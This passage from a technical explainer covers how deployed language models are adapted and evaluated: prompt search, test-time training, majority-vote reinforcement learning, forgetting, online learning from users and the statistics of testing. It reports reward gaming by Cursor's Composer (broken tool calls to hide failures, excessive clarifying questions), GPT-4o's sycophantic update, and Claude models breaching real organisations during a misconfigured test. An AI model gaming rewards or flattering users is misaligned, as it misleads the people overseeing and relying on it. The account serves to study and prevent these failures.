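Keeping the old prompt as a fallback does not fully prevent this. GEPA's pool includes the starting prompt, so the prompt it finally chooses always scores at least as well as the starting prompt on the validation questions. Yet on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a version of GEPA that also merges prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on new questions from 36.9% to 28.2%. Zhang's guarantee for simulated robots does not apply here because it depended on replaying a gait exactly, and new questions differ from those in the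 validation set.

A safer rule is to keep separate test sets for the tasks that matter and to reject a new prompt if it does clearly worse on any of them. The drop should be clear because an equally good prompt will often score slightly lower on at least one set by chance. If the software can recognise the type of request, the operator can also use different prompts for different tasks. In Commey's tests, using the best prompt for each task would pass 79 of the 90 cases, ten more than the best single prompt. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the same cases were used to choose the prompts and to score them.

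## Updating a language model's weights after deployment

Unlike a new prompt, further training changes the model's weights. It can improve the model's answers more than putting the same examples in a prompt does, but it needs some signal of what a better answer would be, and it can damage skills the model already has. After deployment, the signal may come from a few worked examples, from the model's own answers to new questions, or from users' reactions.

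### Training on a handful of examples

*Test-time training* updates a model's weights during use, with data from the task it is about to do. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tests this method on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has two to seven examples of an input grid and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The model must apply the rule to a new grid. It has two attempts, and an answer with even one wrong cell scores nothing.

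So few examples cannot train billions of weights. The software therefore freezes the original weights and trains an *adapter*, which consists of two small matrices for each large one:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is an original weight matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the small matrices, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The *rank* $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

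For each puzzle, the software goes through these steps:

1. It hides the output of one example and keeps the others as demonstrations, which makes a practice puzzle with a known answer. It repeats this for every example.
2. It makes more practice puzzles by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. It takes a small number of gradient steps, each of which changes the adapter's weights slightly to make the correct outputs more likely.
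4. It solves the real puzzle in several transformed versions, reverses the transformations and submits the two answers that win a vote.

The next puzzle gets a new adapter.

With this procedure, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights raised its share of solved puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1% on a public set of 400. Part of the gain came from the voting, and the researchers had already trained the model on synthetic puzzles of the same kind. In tests with a smaller model, leaving out the transformed puzzles reduced the number of puzzles solved by 55%. Training on separate input–output pairs, without the other examples as demonstrations, reduced it by 38%.

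Combined with another team's model and a system that writes programs, the method scored about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combination scored 47.5% on puzzles that the organisers keep hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and acknowledge that the original model may have seen the public ones.

Rotating a customer's question makes no sense, so the same team's test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, is a better guide for a support assistant. Each task came with ten examples, and the model had no special preparation. It scored 50.5% with the examples in its prompt and 57.8% when it was also trained on them. Scores rose by at least two points on twelve tasks and fell by at least two points on two others. The score for evaluating logical expressions, for instance, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The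 researchers suspect that training helps most with tasks that follow a regular pattern and least with step-by-step calculation, but they leave the question open.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' paper on the ARC competition, called test-time training a dominant approach among entries based on language models. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes an entry that took only 64 training steps per puzzle, or about 51 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Preparing the model beforehand had taken 98 hours on a much more powerful card.

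A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the previous year's methods scored in the low single digits on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry, NVARC, reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. NVARC kept the test-time training of an earlier entry and added synthetic data, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts at 103,000 puzzles. *ARCANA* (2026) still trains a rank-8 adapter for 50 steps before its other components run. Training on the task has remained useful, but like a damaged robot's search, it depends heavily on what the designers prepared in advance.

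### Learning from unlabelled questions

Test-time training on examples needs someone to supply correct answers. After a change in conditions, an operator may have thousands of new questions and no answers. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, showed that an image classifier could learn something from such data by becoming more confident. For each image, the classifier gives every class $c$ a probability $p_c$, and the *entropy* of these probabilities measures its uncertainty:

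$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Tent changes the model's weights to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.67, and 90% and 10% give 0.33. The researchers expected lower entropy to help because confident predictions had lower error rates on their data.

The formula doesn't use the correct class, so the classifier could also reduce entropy by becoming sure of wrong answers. For a single image, it could give all the probability to whichever class was already most likely. Tent limits this risk by updating on a batch of images at once and by changing less than 1% of the weights. Its error rate on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler method that only recalculated the network's normalisation statistics.

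When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the classifier's predictions were wrong at the start, so its confidence was a poor guide for adaptation. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) surveys the methods that followed. Research on one of them found that training on the most uncertain images can do harm, and according to the survey, errors may accumulate as adaptation continues.

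*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used agreement between a language model's answers in place of confidence. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Each sampled answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

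The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after training on the questions of each test without their answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model in the same family scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty, which suggests that something other than difficulty was causing failures. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest problems, and its answers to them shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. It may have learned partly to reach an answer within the token limit.

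The method also used many trials. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and training ran for 80 episodes. If each episode was one pass through the questions, the model generated more than 150,000 answers.

### When the majority is wrong

On AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit". Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question whose answer is 15. Seventeen answers are 12, five are 15, and the other 78 are scattered over many wrong numbers. Because 12 wins the vote, 17 wrong answers earn a reward and the five correct ones do not. The 78 scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so 78% of the rewards are right.

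Yes-or-no questions have no such protection, because all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the majority is wrong, so is every reward. With nine independent samples, each right with probability $p$, the majority is correct with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 65 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 95% |
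| 40% | 27% | 5% |

Taking more samples makes the majority vote more reliable only on questions the model already tends to answer correctly. On other questions, it makes a wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for questions with two possible answers. Extra samples remove chance from the vote, but in general nobody can identify a wrong majority without outside information.

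Training then strengthens whatever the vote selected. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one round can go. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the new probability is at most

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% can reach 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real training moves more slowly, but in the same direction.

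Training that strengthens a model's existing tendencies can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse. For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, for an average accuracy of 54%. If training makes the model always give the answer it already favored on each question, it gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, and accuracy rises to 70%. If it had instead started at 60% on 30 questions and 40% on the other 70, the same training would lower accuracy from 46% to 30%.

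He and colleagues saw much the same in practice when they trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. For 22 problems, training only reinforced the answer the model already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

When the researchers trained the model by majority vote on about 17,000 problems, it at first improved as much as when they trained it on the true answers. After that, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings delayed this collapse, but even with the most stable settings it came after about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces such a collapse to the majority answers used as labels. The share of these that were correct declined before performance did, and training stayed stable when the researchers left out the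 wrong ones.

Errors can also spread between questions, because training on each one changes the same weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that collapse was more severe with more training questions. This fits He and colleagues' finding that small question sets are much safer. In their tests, a model could get better at unseen problems while training reinforced its wrong answers to others.

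The remedies vary in how much outside information they add. Wang, Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when the vote is divided, and their method matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. But it does not catch errors when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, because that answer wins a clear majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the answers, which can overturn a wrong majority answer. *Learning on the Job* (2025) first trains the model on relevant tasks from an existing collection. In mathematics tests on one model with 8 billion weights, combining this step with later majority-vote training worked better than either method alone.

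Whether voting helps a support assistant depends on what has changed. If customers start phrasing familiar questions in a new way, the model may still be right more often than wrong, and voting could help. If the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model trained on the old policy will answer "30 days" almost every time, and training on that nearly unanimous vote will make the outdated answer harder to correct.

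### Forgetting earlier skills

The same weights serve many tasks, so training on one can lower performance on another. When the loss is severe, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. To measure it, they test the model on earlier tasks after every update. If $a_{k,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after update $k$, the amount forgotten by update $K$ is commonly defined as

$$F_j = \max_{k<K} a_{k,j} - a_{K,j}$$

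Suppose an assistant answers 88% of billing questions correctly after its first update, 91% after its second and 84% after its third. Its forgetting is seven percentage points, the drop from its highest earlier score to its latest. With small test sets, this formula slightly exaggerates forgetting, because the highest earlier score tends to be a lucky one.

This measure covers only the skills that someone thought to test. Zuo and colleagues trained their model on one benchmark at a time and found that it also improved on the others. But those benchmarks mostly test mathematics, so the result does not show whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as writing a polite letter.

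Whether tasks interfere with each other depends on how easily the model can tell them apart. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one adapter on all the ARC puzzles, it solved 24% fewer than separate adapters did. On BIG-Bench Hard, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. Their explanation is that ARC puzzles look alike but follow different rules, while the written instructions in BIG-Bench Hard make each task easy to recognise. A support assistant that serves several companies with different refund rules could be closer to the ARC case.

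How long a change lasts also matters. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists duration among the main ways methods differ. An adapter for one ARC puzzle does no lasting harm because it is not used for the next one. In a system that updates continually, each update builds on the last, so small losses can add up.

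Afdideh and colleagues list retraining the model on all the old and new data as a protection against forgetting. This can be very expensive for a large model, so developers often mix a sample of old examples into the new data instead. They can also limit how much the weights change, either by penalising distance from the old model, as $\beta$ does, or by training only a small part of the network, but stricter limits reduce how much the model can learn.

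Adapters are a partial solution because removing one restores the original model exactly, and an operator can keep separate adapters for separate tasks. The software must then choose the right one for each request. An active adapter can still impair skills it was not trained for, so the operator has to run the old tests with it switched on.

### Learning from live users

A popular product can collect far more feedback than a laboratory test. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on its customers' reactions several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes this for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key.

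Tab also has to learn when to suggest nothing, because bad suggestions are distracting. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so the model gets a higher reward by making no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

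The training method is a policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's action, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of that action, and $R$ is the reward. The update makes an action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if its reward was negative. The formula holds only for actions that the current model chose, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and gather fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. At the reported 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per update.

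The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours. The software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version on a set of tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer 1.5 improved as follows:

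| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error. Measuring changes this small requires a product with very many users. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy enough to require large batches of data.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing *tool calls* in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the chance of success is 20%. An attempt with valid calls then scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded one counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

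A second exploit was harder to recognise as one. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often appropriate, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. Engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in simulation, because users who want their work done will object, provided that the reward captures what users want. In both exploits, the reward failed to do this, and Cursor discovered the drop in edits through monitoring. Users' reactions can also be misleading, since people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

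### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model markedly *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

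OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish tests that separate these causes, so the contribution of the ratings remains uncertain. The company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

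The tests before release had mostly looked good, though OpenAI's stored evaluations did not include one for sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on them, and testing more users would only have made the result look more certain.

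Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

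OpenAI then changed its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as sycophancy or unreliability, can block a release even if A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests are part of the checks before release.
- Spot checks by experienced testers carry more weight.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements include known limitations, even for small updates.

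The new tests cover a failure OpenAI now knows about. For failures nobody has thought to measure, OpenAI still depends on testers and volunteers noticing a problem, and on someone being willing to delay a release because of it.

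## What language-model tests cost and how many are needed

A trial of a language-model candidate averages its results on many tasks, usually marked pass or fail, so the score depends on which tasks are in the set. The score also depends on chance. A language model normally draws each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same candidate can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

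The variation between runs is easiest to see in *agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured it with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The study tested twelve combinations of model, settings and *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Each combination attempted all 500 tasks ten times, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts at each task, it solved 53% of the tasks at least once but only 16% every time. Scores on a single task can vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

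Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much after they set the *temperature* to zero, which should remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token is most likely, and one different token early in a run can lead to a different solution.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first group right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer vary, but its score depends more heavily on which questions are in the set. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, the total variance with one answer per question stays the same, and asking each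 question several times no longer reduces it.

### What one trial costs

Model providers charge by the token. The four models in *TraceBench* (2026) cost between $0.30 and $5 per million input tokens and between $1.20 and $30 per million output tokens. Agents use many input tokens because the scaffold resends the record of earlier steps to the model at every new step. An average run in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues used about 430,000 tokens and 31 tool calls.

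Costs vary greatly between tests. *CFAgentBench* (2026) covers office tasks in construction finance, and *Video2World* (2026) tests coding agents on building interactive worlds from videos. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of 242 agent evaluations from a public leaderboard, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) surveys the most expensive tests.

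| Test | Size | Cost for one candidate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction finance | 40 tasks, five runs each | $1–3 for open models, an estimated $12–57 at Claude prices | *CFAgentBench* |
| Airline customer service | 50 tasks | $22 median, $180 maximum | Ndzomga |
| Software repair | 50 tasks | $163 median, $1,600 maximum | Ndzomga |
| General assistance (GAIA) | 165 tasks | $140 median, $2,829 maximum | Ndzomga |
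| Worlds from videos | 222 tasks | About $3,100 for each of the two dearest models | *Video2World* |
| Reproducing research papers | 20 papers | About $9,500, including grading | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

Most of these figures are for a single pass through the tasks. Testing nine models once on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 for the leaderboard that Ndzomga used, so eight passes would cost about $320,000.

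Tests also take time. The slowest model in *Video2World* took an average of 82 minutes per task, so running all 222 tasks one after another would take more than twelve days. Software can run tasks in parallel, whereas a single robot has to test gaits one at a time. But a search that uses each round of results to write the next prompts still has to wait for each round to finish before starting the next.

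If no program can check the answers, a person or an LLM has to grade them. A specialist paid $60 an hour who takes five minutes per answer would cost $5 per answer, more than the median cost of running any of the tasks in Ndzomga's data. An LLM judge is cheaper, but for the research papers, using one to grade a single attempt against a detailed list of criteria still cost about $66.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

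If a candidate passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a system succeeds on 70% of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, which is wide enough to include both a clear improvement and a clear regression.

Comparing two candidates takes more tasks, because both scores are uncertain. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to detect a true difference $\delta$. With the usual conventions, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, it is

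$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference on one task. If each candidate gets its own random sample of tasks and passes about 70% of them, $V = 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42$. Detecting a difference of two points then takes about 8,200 tasks per candidate. At the median cost per task in Ndzomga's data, the 16,400 runs would cost about $7,000 for airline customer service and $53,000 for software repair. With only 100 tasks per candidate, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 18 points.

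Testing both candidates on the same tasks reduces $V$. A hard task is usually hard for both, so a sample with too many hard tasks lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Tasks that both candidates pass or both fail contribute nothing to the difference. If the candidates get different results on a share $q$ of tasks, then $V = q - \delta^2$.

| True difference | Separate tasks | Same tasks, results differ on 21% | Same tasks, results differ on 10% |
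|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,200 | 4,100 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 3,700 | 1,800 | 860 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 650 | 310 |

The middle of the three columns is typical for two different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests $V$ is close to $p(1-p)$, half its value for separate tasks. Two versions of one prompt can give more similar results than two models do, which lowers $V$. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured values of $V$ from about 0.03 to 0.2 when small models rewrote their own instructions. At those values, detecting a two-point difference takes between 600 and 3,900 shared tasks.

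An operator with few tasks can also run each one several times and average the results, which reduces the noise from the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems. If a model solves about half of them, its score must differ from another model's by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. The threshold falls to 8 points when the analysis compares the models problem by problem, and to 2 to 4 points when it also averages many answers to each problem. New tasks are still better than repeated runs if they cost the same, because they reduce both sources of noise.

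In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine passes through the 500 software problems, or 4,500 runs per candidate. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 36 passes, or 18,000 runs per candidate. These numbers are consistent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, which measures variation on a fixed set of tasks. They therefore apply to finding the better agent on those 500 problems, and an operator who cares about next month's problems needs a wider margin.

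Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12, and correcting this lowers the number to 727. But the example also assumes that the model's answers have no randomness. With one sampled answer per question and evenly spread question difficulty, the test would need about 3,600 questions, so 1,000 is a modest target for a model that samples its answers.

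All these calculations treat the tasks as independent, but ten rewordings of one customer's question are closer to one task than to ten. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported, and reaching the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as many tasks.

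### Why the winner looks better than it is

As with gaits, the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so it tends to be too high, and more so with more candidates. This is called the *winner's curse*. Suppose an operator tests 20 prompts, each on a different set of 100 tasks, and all have a true success rate of 70%. The highest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner appears about 8.6 points better than it is. Testing every prompt on the same tasks reduces this error, because some of the luck is then common to all of them. If half the variance is shared, the error falls to about 6.1 points.

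Real prompts differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer usually brings some true gain. Hu and Tang model this with a formula from animal breeding. If true success rates vary between prompts with standard deviation $s$ and measurement errors have standard deviation $e$, the expected share of the winner's measured lead that is real is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Suppose $s$ is 3 points and each of 20 prompts is tested on its own set of 100 tasks. The highest-scoring prompt scores about 10 points above the average prompt, but only 3 of those points reflect a real advantage. With 400 tasks each, it scores 7 points above the average, and 4.5 of those points are real. Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore yields a prompt that is 1.5 points better and reduces the overestimate of its advantage from about 7 points to 2.5.

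Prompt-rewriting software repeats the selection many times, usually on the same tasks. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a small model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each round, and the software kept the best if it beat the current one. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting banking requests and solving school mathematics problems. With 16 tasks, the final prompt's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 other tasks. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA and a later version of MIPRO. With 16 validation questions, validation scores overstated the improvement by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPRO.

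In a separate set of runs, the researchers scored every version on the 600 other tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. When most rewrites make performance worse, many of those that appear better only scored well by chance.

The remedy is to score the starting prompt and the winner on *held-out* tasks, which play no part in the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though nobody has trained the model on the tasks, because selection alone biases the score. In Hu and Tang's experiments, using 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. With that much error, 64 tasks are enough to show that an apparent 20-point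 gain isn't real, but too few to confirm a 2-point gain.

Testing the chosen prompt on held-out tasks corrects its reported score but doesn't improve the choice. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, including one that picked each winner on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole searches, none of these rules reliably produced better prompts than keeping the highest scorer. Using more tasks to choose between prompts led to better prompts for classifying questions but not for mathematics.

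The held-out set stays fresh only while nobody uses its scores to choose between candidates. If the operator rejects the winner after the check and tries the runner-up on the same tasks, the set is being used for selection. Keeping a separate set is difficult soon after a change in conditions, when there may be only 200 recent questions with reliable answers. Holding back half of them doubles the variance of the scores that guide the search.

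### Getting by with fewer tests

Some tasks give little information about which candidate is better because nearly all candidates pass or nearly all fail. In a simple model, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of passing. This product is 0.25 for a task that half the candidates pass and 0.09 for one that 90% pass.

Choosing the most informative questions can greatly shorten an ordinary question-and-answer test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a method that cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Reductions for agent tests are much smaller. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest subsets that preserve the ranking of computer-use agents,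 and needed 50 of the 295 tasks in one benchmark but 52 of the 63 in its successor.

Ndzomga then tested whether the subsets still worked for agents unlike those used to choose them. The subsets ranked agents much as the full tests did, with an average correlation between the two rankings of 0.93 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 0.95 for agents submitted later. They predicted full scores less reliably. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the subsets explained only 65% of the variation in scores for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 90% in the easiest comparison.

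A good overall ranking may not help an operator choose between an old prompt and a new one when their scores differ by only two points. In the same comparison with new scaffolds, the best methods put about 90% of pairs in the right order, and the pairs they got wrong probably mostly had similar scores. The subset also omits tasks that nearly every earlier agent passed, and a failure on one of those would be a clear sign that a new prompt had broken something. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares methods of choosing tasks separately on finding failures early and on estimating a success rate.

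The filter needs full results from at least five to ten agents before it can select tasks. It can also leave few tasks to use. On one scientific programming benchmark, only 4 of 65 fell in the middle range. A large jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy, and Ndzomga recommends returning to the full test when that happens.

These experiments tested changed agents on the same tasks. When users' questions change, the tasks become out of date. For example, a subset chosen in spring has no questions about a product launched in summer, and nobody knows how hard those questions are. The old subset can still help check that familiar tasks work, but the operator needs a sample of recent requests to find out how well the assistant handles the change.

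Another way to cut testing costs is to choose each question based on the answers so far, as some computerised exams do. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists two methods from 2025, TailoredBench and Active Evaluation Acquisition, that select questions to suit the model being tested. Wang is sceptical of relying on a few well-chosen questions when a model's answers vary a lot, because one pass or fail is then weak evidence about either the model or the question. Giving each candidate different questions also loses the benefit of comparing them on the same ones.

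Software can also drop weak candidates early, as successive halving does. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) simulates choosing among software agents for 1 to 25% of the cost of testing them all in full. It separately limits the chosen agent's running cost, since the most accurate candidate may be too expensive to deploy. *EarlyEval* (2026) shortens runs by predicting their outcomes and stopping early. On three benchmarks, success rates and rankings stayed close to those from complete runs, even for agents the predictor had not seen. Predicting outcomes is harder for new kinds of task, because the early signs of success may be different.

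### When a test has side effects

Answering a stored question changes nothing outside the test, but an agent with real tools can send an email, issue a refund or delete a customer's record, and may do so on every run. If one run changes a database, the next starts from different conditions and the two scores are no longer comparable. Operators therefore test agents on copies of their systems, with simulated payments and messages, and restore the copies after every run. This adds work to each run, as resetting does in physical trials.

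The copy also has to be isolated from the real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models breached three organisations during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. An agent that has been told it is in a simulation may still be able to reach real systems, so the operator has to check the network connections and permissions before the first run and watch what the agent does during the runs.

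## When the evaluator is biased or can be gamed

Running more tests brings a score closer to the evaluator's long-run average, which may differ from the true value. Suppose an assistant resolves 70% of its conversations, but an LLM judge passes 80% of them. On 100 conversations, the judge's score has a 95% confidence interval of about 72 to 88%. On 5,000 conversations, the interval narrows to about 79 to 81%, but it is still centered 10 points too high.

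The equation for a trial therefore needs a term for *bias*, the part of the error that repetition does not remove:

$$\bar{y}(x) = f(x) + b(x) + \bar{\varepsilon}$$

The evaluator's average score for candidate $x$ over $n$ tasks is $f(x) + b(x) + \bar{\varepsilon}$, where $f(x)$ is the candidate's true quality, $b(x)$ is the evaluator's bias on that candidate, and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the average noise. If the tasks are independent and the noise on each has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $b(x)^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Adding tasks therefore reduces only the noise term, $\sigma^2/n$.

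A bias that is the same for every candidate cancels out in a comparison, but one that differs between candidates can change which candidate wins. For example, if a judge adds 10 points to a prompt that produces long answers and 2 points to one that produces short answers, the second prompt must be more than 8 points better to win.

### Why a search finds the evaluator's errors

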